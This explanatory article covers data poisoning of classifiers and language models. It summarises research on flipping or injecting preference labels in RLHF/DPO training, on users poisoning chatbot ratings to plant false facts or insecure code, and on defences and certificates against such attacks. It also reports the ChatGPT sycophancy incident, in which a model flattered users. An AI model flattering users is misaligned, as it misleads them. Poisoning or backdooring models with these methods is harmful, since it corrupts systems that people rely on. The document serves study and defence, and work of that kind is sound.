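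Graf and colleagues also examined online advertisements as a way to put text on other people's pages, but this method doesn't work. A script loads the advertisement after the page opens, so the archived page contains only an empty slot and the advertisement's text never reaches the training set.

### Labels return with preferences

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, but not necessarily one that gives helpful answers. Developers therefore show people a prompt x with two answers, y and z, and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

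P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If the two answers score 3 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first 88% of the time, because σ(3 − 1) ≈ 0.88. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

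The label in each comparison is the choice between y and z, so flipping it swaps the winner and the loser. Because the formula is logistic regression on the difference between two answers, a flip changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the current scores are, as in the fraud detector.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the corresponding result for DPO with a simplified language model, in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the model's current parameters. An attacker with a particular target model in mind therefore has to find comparisons whose shifts add up to the right total. Let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target, and β a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. The attacker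 then needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips to reach the target exactly. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard in general.

The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so g grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. An attacker who wants the same target model with twice as many comparisons should expect to need about twice as many flips. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of injected comparisons also grows in proportion to the data set. This is consistent with the 250-document result, because Souly and colleagues changed the model's behaviour only after a rare trigger, whereas this attacker has to change behaviour that every honest comparison also influences.

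Yang and colleagues also tested two search methods on real comparisons from the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences data set. With 50 comparisons, both found a set of seven flips that the researchers had chosen in advance. The test shows that an attacker can find a good set of flips when one exists, but it doesn't show how many flips an attack on a real target would need.

### The cheapest set of flips

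An annotator who can change only which answer is marked as preferred is perhaps the most realistic attacker at this stage. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues asked how few labels such an attacker has to flip in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025). Their method starts from an existing attack and looks for a smaller set of flips that would produce the same reward model.

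A cheaper set can exist because the reward model sees each answer only through a limited number of features. Write dᵢ for the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and θᵢ for its label, 1 if the first answer won and 0 if the second did. If the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights w, it stops where

Σ (σ(w · dᵢ) − θᵢ) dᵢ = 0.

The labels affect the result only through the sum Σ θᵢdᵢ. With n features, that sum is a vector of n numbers, however many comparisons there are. If there are many more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels give the same sum and therefore the same reward model.

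For example, a reward model might have one feature, answer length, and be trained on four comparisons in which annotators always preferred the shorter answer. An attacker might want the model to stop penalising length.

| Comparison | Extra length of the longer answer | Original winner | Three flips | One flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | shorter | **longer** | shorter |
| 2 | 100 words | shorter | **longer** | shorter |
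| 3 | 100 words | shorter | **longer** | shorter |
| 4 | 300 words | shorter | shorter | **longer** |

Flipping the first three labels adds 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 words to the sum, and flipping only the fourth also adds 300. In both cases, training gives length a weight of zero. The attacker needs two fewer flips by choosing the comparison in which the answers differ most in length.

For thousands of features, the attacker can let a computer find the cheapest combination. Let ζᵢ be the change to label i. The problem is then:

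minimise Σ |ζᵢ|, with Σ ζᵢdᵢ equal to the change that the original attack made, and every θᵢ + ζᵢ between 0 and 1.

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly. It allows fractional labels, so it avoids the search through combinations that made Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's problem hard. The attacker then has to round the fractions to actual choices, so the resulting reward model is only approximately the same.

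Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to RLHFPoison, an attack that makes a language model write longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels. They trained three models with DPO, which adjusts the features as well as the weights, so the equation above no longer holds exactly. The table shows how many flips the method saved and how much longer each set of flips made the model's answers than those of a model trained on honest labels.

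| Data set | Model | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons) | Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
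| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings were larger on the larger data set, as the theory predicts. On a third data set, with only 3,820 comparisons, the method saved nothing because the models had more features than there were training examples. The reduced attack was also sometimes less effective. On HH-RLHF, a 30% saving halved the attack's effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The attack kept about 80% of its effect on the two Llama models, though those results varied a lot between runs.

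Even the more efficient attack needs a great deal of access. Five percent of HH-RLHF is about 8,000 labels, and flipping 30% fewer still means flipping about 5,600. The attacker also has to know the whole data set and be able to flip any label in it. An insider or a large group of annotators working together fits this description better than one annotator with an assigned list. As with Jha and colleagues' label-only backdoors, the hard part is computing which labels to flip.

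### A user who writes the prompt and the rating

A chatbot user can write a prompt and rate the model's answer, while an annotator judges answers to prompts that somebody else chose. If the developer trains on the user's rating, the user has created a new record and given it its first label, but has only partial control of its features because the model writes the answer.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied whether an attacker can teach a model something false just by prompting it and rating its answers. The attacker words prompts so that the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, then approves only the false one, which inserts a mislabelled example into the training data. The prompts need to produce both answers because there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave the false one, and the rating would teach it little if it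 always did.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, and 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% were poisoned. The rest came from a public data set, used in place of ratings from honest users. The researchers trained the model with KTO, a method that uses single answers marked good or bad instead of comparisons between answers.

One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Before the attack, it chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions. A privileged attacker, who can write the false answers directly into the training data, raised this to 97%, and the model also gave the false answer to 93% of open-ended questions. An ordinary user, who controls only prompts and ratings, raised it to 51%, or to 65% when the prompts also included the question that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. Random guessing would select the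 false statement half the time, so the 51% could reflect uncertainty rather than acceptance of the false claim.

| False content | Attacker writes | Chosen in two-option questions | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Prompt, answer and rating | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompt and rating | 51–65% | Almost never at this dose |
| False financial news | Prompt and rating | 81% | Almost never at this dose |
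| Insecure code | Prompt and rating | 53% | 60% |

The figure for financial news started from 34% because the unpoisoned model already agreed with many of the false headlines. The attack worked best on code, where it made the model omit a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a model's existing behavior is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. For the invented animal and the false news, the model returned to its old answers to open-ended questions, even with up to 40% of the ratings poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

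The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 honest ones still produced the false choice 73% of the time. If the pattern held at the scale of a commercial chatbot, one persistent user could be a threat, as the paper argues. But a large service could collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and the experiments don't show that the pattern continues at that scale.

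The training method also made a big difference. With DPO, the false choice appeared in about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open-ended answers. These rates are much lower than 51% or 65%, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to the KTO results.

The researchers simulated the whole pipeline and did not submit ratings to a commercial service. They assembled the attacker's ratings themselves and trained on all of them, whereas a company might remove near-identical prompts, limit how much each account contributes or discard most ratings. The study therefore shows what could happen if a developer trained on such ratings without filtering them. The researchers did check that models would produce the mixture of answers the attack needs, and found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave the false answer about 47% of the time and GPT-5 about 43%.

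Repeated training on the same poisoned data doesn't seem to weaken a preference attack. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the DPO data for Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that works with both images and text, and trained it on that data five times. On two of the attack tasks, the effect was strong after the second pass and stayed stable through the fifth. By contrast, Souly et al. and Graf et al. saw the effect of poisoning weaken when they continued training on clean data.

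### What developers do with user ratings

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company trains its models on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI wrote this after withdrawing an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the ratings entered training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem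 worse.

The incident is evidence that user ratings can change a deployed model's behaviour. It doesn't help much in estimating how many false ratings an attacker would need, because the bias came from a huge number of honest users whose ratings favoured the same behaviour. A small group of attackers would have to compete with those ratings, unless it targeted a subject that hardly anyone else asks about.

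The sycophantic update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout. A poisoned model that behaved normally except on one narrow subject would probably be harder to detect.

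Other developers keep user ratings further from training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on repeatedly improving chatbots in production, found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and often waited to give one until the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying thank you or good night. A model rewarded for likely approval would therefore learn to be wordy and flattering. The share of positive ratings also varied with the kind of conversation, so the predictor could be accurate by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the answer.

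The developers of these chatbots now use the predicted ratings only as additional scores for ranking several answers that the model has already written. A false rating can still influence which answers they select, but the other scores also affect the choice, and the system can't select an answer that the model never wrote.

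## Detecting each method and proving limits on its damage

An attacker who injects data has to produce whole records, which leaves evidence in the features, the accounts and the timing. To outnumber ten unpaid orders at a parcel locker, for example, the attacker needs eleven paid ones. These would probably resemble one another, come from new accounts that share a card or an address, and arrive within a few days. The attacker can spread them over several months and use different cards, but that takes more time and money.

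A flip leaves genuine features, so the evidence is a label that disagrees with the labels of similar records.

| Evidence | Injected records | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Grows | Stays the same |
| Features | May be odd, or nearly identical to each other | Genuine |
| Accounts and timing | May be linked or come in a burst | Those of the original orders |
| Label compared with similar records | May agree or disagree | Usually disagrees |
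| Log of label changes | Usually empty | Shows the change, unless the attacker bypassed the log |

The shop can also check the detector's accuracy after each retraining run, though this works better for some models than for others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipping 5% of the labels in MNIST lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for logistic regression and 2.8 for a linear SVM, but by only 0.6 for a random forest. Staff might mistake a drop of half a point for normal variation, and a targeted attack may not lower accuracy at all.

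### Filtering out unusual records

A common defence against injection is to remove outliers before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated approximate upper bounds on the loss of a model whose owner does this. The same three researchers then looked for attacks that get past the filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters, which remove records that

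- lie far from the average of their class,
- lie far from that average along the line between the two classes,
- have a high loss under a model trained on the whole set,
- lie far from their nearest neighbours, or
- do not fit the main directions in which the data vary.

All five filters judge a record by comparing it with a training set that already contains the poison. The attackers exploited this by placing their records close together. A single €5,000 order from a day-old account is far from every other order, but if an attacker places six such orders, each has five close neighbours. A group of poisoned records also pulls the class average towards itself, and a model trained on the group learns to fit it, which lowers the loss on those records. The attackers also limited their search for damaging records to ones the filters would accept.

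With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Older attacks that weren't designed to get past the filters failed. The new attacks barely affected a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, so the damage possible within the filters' limits depends heavily on the data. A shop can also search for groups of near-identical records as evidence of poisoning, though honest customers also repeat their orders.

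Outlier filters offer less protection against flips. A filter has a chance only if it compares the features with the label.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a method that makes this comparison and corrects suspicious labels instead of deleting the records. It does the following for each record:

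1. Find the k records with the most similar features, leaving out the record itself.
2. Find the most common label among these neighbours and the share of them that have it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the record that label.

The next example has five orders from day-old accounts to one parcel locker, which differ only in amount. The attacker has flipped the label of the €290 order, while an honest new customer placed and paid for the €340 order. With k = 3 and η = 0.5, the method gives these results:

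| Order | What happened | Stored label | Three nearest orders | Neighbours labelled "not paid" | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €290 | not paid | paid (flipped) | €300, €310, €320 | 3 of 3 | **not paid** |
| €300 | not paid | not paid | €290, €310, €320 | 2 of 3 | not paid |
| €310 | not paid | not paid | €290, €300, €320 | 2 of 3 | not paid |
| €320 | not paid | not paid | €300, €310, €340 | 2 of 3 | not paid |
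| €340 | paid | paid | €300, €310, €320 | 3 of 3 | **not paid** |

The method repairs the flipped label but also mislabels the honest customer's order as fraud. Raising η doesn't help, because all three neighbours of each order went unpaid. An injected order such as order 7 would look the same as the honest one, so the method would block that attack too, but it would still mislabel the honest order.

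Paudice and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, using a linear classifier and 100 training records each time. They chose k using a small validation set that the attacker could not touch. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the cancer and spam data and slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

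They expected the method to relabel similar shares of genuine records in both classes, so the mistakes would roughly balance. Their classes were of similar size, but fraud is usually rare. If 1% of a shop's orders go unpaid and most of these resemble paid ones, the method will mostly relabel real frauds as "paid", which is what a fraudster wants.

Relabelling can also complete an attack. Suppose an attacker has changed the labels of six of ten similar unpaid orders to "paid", and the shop uses k = 9. Each of the other four orders has six "paid" neighbours and three "not paid" ones, so the method relabels all four as "paid". Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that detecting attack records that work together requires more advanced methods.

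### Checking for a backdoor made of labels

For photographs, detection also depends on how the defender measures similarity. Dey and Islam tested this on the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues, with 1,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10. They scored each check by the probability that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. In an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, a nearest-neighbour check scored only 0.546 when it used features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. The network had learned to place the relabelled dogs among the cats. The same check scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on the labels.

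Their most effective check compared each image's DINOv2 features with the averages of its labelled class and of the other classes. They deleted the images that fitted another class best relative to their own, then retrained the classifier. Before running the attacks, they had counted how many images of the original class could be given the false label and still have the same label as at least half of their neighbours.

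| Attack | Images that could take the false label unnoticed | Success without a defence | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars as trucks | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats as dogs | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs as cats | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The check worked best when the two classes looked very different. For the truck attack, it deleted 6% of the training set, while SPECTRE, the defence Jha and colleagues had recommended, deleted 20% and left the attack with a 1% success rate. Some of the remaining success against dogs is ordinary error, since a classifier trained on clean labels also misclassified 6% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

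A high detection score did not guarantee a safer model. On the dog attack, a method called Confident Learning scored slightly higher than the class-average check (0.959 against 0.951). But after the same number of deletions, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 26% with the class-average check. The score covers the whole ranking of images, while the defender deletes only those at the top.

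The class-average check was also easier to evade. When the attacker chose flips to get past it, it caught only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour check caught 58.5% of the same flips. But being limited to inconspicuous flips weakened the dog attack, which then worked less than about 30% of the time even before the defender deleted anything.

### Cleaning from a few confirmed examples

Clean-label attacks give a defender no false label to look for. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead start from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection measures how similar every other image is to these. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is

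Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ),

where sⱼ is its similarity to confirmed example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts e^3.9 ≈ 49.4 times as much as a clean one, and the estimate is 98.8/118.8, or 83%. If the image were equally similar to all 22 examples, the estimate would be 2/22, or 9%.

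| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Type | Success without a defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | targeted, no trigger | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | targeted, no trigger | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | targeted, no trigger | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | backdoor | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | backdoor | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | backdoor | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | backdoor | 94% | 46% |

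In the attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted between 769 and 995 images in total. Deep k-NN, which checks neighbours' labels, found only 19 to 219 of the poisoned images, but this was enough to cut the attacks' success to 20% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, SAGE found about half of the poisoned images and lowered one attack's success from 30% to 10%.

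These attacks altered existing images and kept their labels, which is strictly input modification rather than injection, though clean-label injections of the same images would leave similar evidence. Han and colleagues did not test label flipping, and SAGE is poorly suited to it because its score depends only on the image. A picture of a truck gets the same score whether its label is "truck" or "deer".

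The defender also has to find the first two poisoned images. If 1% of the set is poisoned, an expert who recognises every poisoned image would need to inspect about 200 images at random. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images, and at that miss rate the number rises to about 1,400. They have not tested SAGE against an attacker who makes the poisoned images dissimilar to one another.

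### Certificates from a vote

A certificate does not require the defender to recognise poisoned data. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the method of Levine and Feizi, limits how many models each record can influence:

1. Split the training set into k parts using a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself, so that adding one record never moves another.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed so that the same part always produces the same model.
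3. For each new input, let the models vote.

An added or deleted record affects one part and therefore at most one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result cannot change until the number of added and deleted records exceeds

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose the shop splits 100,000 orders into 25 parts, and the models vote 18 to 7 that a new order will go unpaid. The margin is 11 votes, so the certificate is ⌊11/2⌋ = 5. Five changed votes would leave the result at 13 to 12, while a sixth would reverse it. Since DPA counts a flip as a deletion plus an insertion, the certificate covers five injected orders, or two flips and one injected order.

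The shop can calculate this without a clean copy of its data. If its training set differs from the clean one by at most five changes, models trained on the clean set would have given the same answer.

With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2. More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model with less data, which is a particular problem for rare cases. If only ten of the shop's orders went to a certain parcel locker, at least 15 of the 25 models train on none of them.

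### Why flips are easier to certify

Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change only labels. The next table compares the two versions by the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. Each certificate covers one image and accounts for an attacker who uses every allowed change against that image.

| Data | Training images | Insertions or deletions | Accuracy | Label flips | Accuracy |
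|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 645 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 392 | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 20 | 89.2% | 176 | 95.8% |

If only the labels are suspect, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on the unlabelled images to extract useful features. Each of the k models then had to learn only how those features relate to the labels in its own part. The figures for CIFAR-10 show how much this helps:

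| Parts | One model's accuracy, own images only | Certified insertions or deletions | One model's accuracy, features from all images | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 9 | 89% | 25 |
| 250 | 35% | 5 | 86% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23% | none | 76% | 392 |

With 1,000 parts, each model has about 50 labelled images. That is too few to learn to recognize trucks from scratch, but enough to learn to assign images to classes that the shared features already separate. Digits are much easier to classify, so the shared features matter less on MNIST.

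The label-only version also assigns each image to a part without using its label, so a flip affects only one vote instead of up to two. This explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10, because ordinary DPA with the same kind of assignment could certify nine flips instead of four, still far fewer than the label-only version's 392.

The larger certificates become invalid if an attacker can add even one image. The label-only version sorts the images and assigns them to the parts in turn, so an image inserted near the start moves all the later ones to different parts. The attacker's image would also influence the shared features that every model uses. A company whose annotators label a fixed collection of photographs could use this version, but a shop whose customers create the records could not.

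Even the larger certificates cover fewer changes than successful attacks on CIFAR-10 have made. Jha and colleagues flipped 1,000 labels to plant their backdoor, and the triggerless attacks in the SAGE tests used 500 poisoned images.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied DPA to a small-format version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images. They split the data into up to 16 parts and made each network narrower as the number of parts grew. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took at least five times as long. With 16 parts, a certificate can cover at most eight changes.

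Wang and Feizi also describe a variant called Temporal Aggregation, which trains each model on data from a different period. It would suit an organization that expects short attacks, which could reach only a few of the models.

### Counting the flips each model can withstand

DPA assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnsembleCert, which calculates how many flips each model can withstand. It then finds the fewest flips an attacker would need to change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction.

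In the 18-to-7 example, the attacker must change six votes. Suppose each part depends only on the features, two of the 18 models change their vote after one flip, and the other 16 need four flips. The smallest successful attack then takes 2 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 18 flips, so the certificate rises from five flips to 17.

To count the flips for a single model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a mathematical equivalence between infinitely wide neural networks and simpler methods that compare a new input with every training record. With two classes and strong enough regularisation, the prediction is the sign of

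Σ yᵢQᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and Qᵢ measures the similarity between training record i and the new input. A flip reverses the sign of one term. If the terms are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1, the total is 6. Flipping one of the 2s lowers it to 2, and flipping the other lowers it to −2, so the attacker needs two flips. The effects add up, so the computer only has to sort the terms.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts, compared with 173 for the same kind of model with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it certified 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These medians are below the earlier results of 392 and 645, even though they cover only correctly classified images, which makes them slightly more generous than Levine and Feizi's measure. EnsembleCert's advance is that it can give a useful certificate with only a few models.

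Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified a single model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Some of its correct predictions were certified at up to 1,000 flips, while the older method cannot certify more than 500 with an ensemble of 1,000 parts. However, the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and its error for a real network shrinks as the network gets wider. The CIFAR-10 model was also simple, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, and it was trained on features that another network had extracted.

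### Exact certificates for small models

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, certify an ordinary training run without splitting the data or assuming an infinitely wide network. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack could do. The certificate is exact when the two values meet, and the upper limit is still valid if time runs out first.

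This is practical only for very small problems. All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer and training sets of 80, 100 or 320 records. With 100 records and an hour to run, the solver could prove which attack was the worst only when the attacker could flip at most five labels.

The result also applies only to one training run, with a fixed random seed and sequence of records. Sosnin and colleagues allow the attacker to change labels, alter features slightly or replace records entirely, but each replacement must take the original's place in the sequence. A customer who places an extra order adds a record to the training set, and this certificate does not cover added records.

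### Attacks outside the certificates

| Certificate | Adding records | Flipping labels | Both together | Largest training set in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | yes | yes, as two changes each | yes | 1.28 million images |
| Label-only DPA | no | yes | no | 60,000 images |
| EnsembleCert | no | yes | no | 60,000 images |
| Mixed-integer programming | no, only replacing them | yes | no | 320 records |

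An attacker who can both inject data and flip labels can avoid a certificate's guarantee by using whichever method it doesn't cover. For example, label-only certificates don't cover a fraudster who pays an old invoice late and also places a few new orders, even if the total number of changes is tiny.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. If 18 of 25 models wrongly accept a fraudulent order, that answer gets the same certificate as a correct answer with the same vote. DPA's certificate covers an input with a backdoor trigger, but it helps only if models trained on clean data would classify that input correctly. None of the four certificates covers tampering with the validation set that the shop uses to choose its threshold.

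A certificate gives no guarantee against an attack that makes more changes than its stated number, although the attack may still fail. The shop therefore has to estimate how many records one attacker could corrupt, and limits on orders per customer, address and card give it some basis for that estimate.
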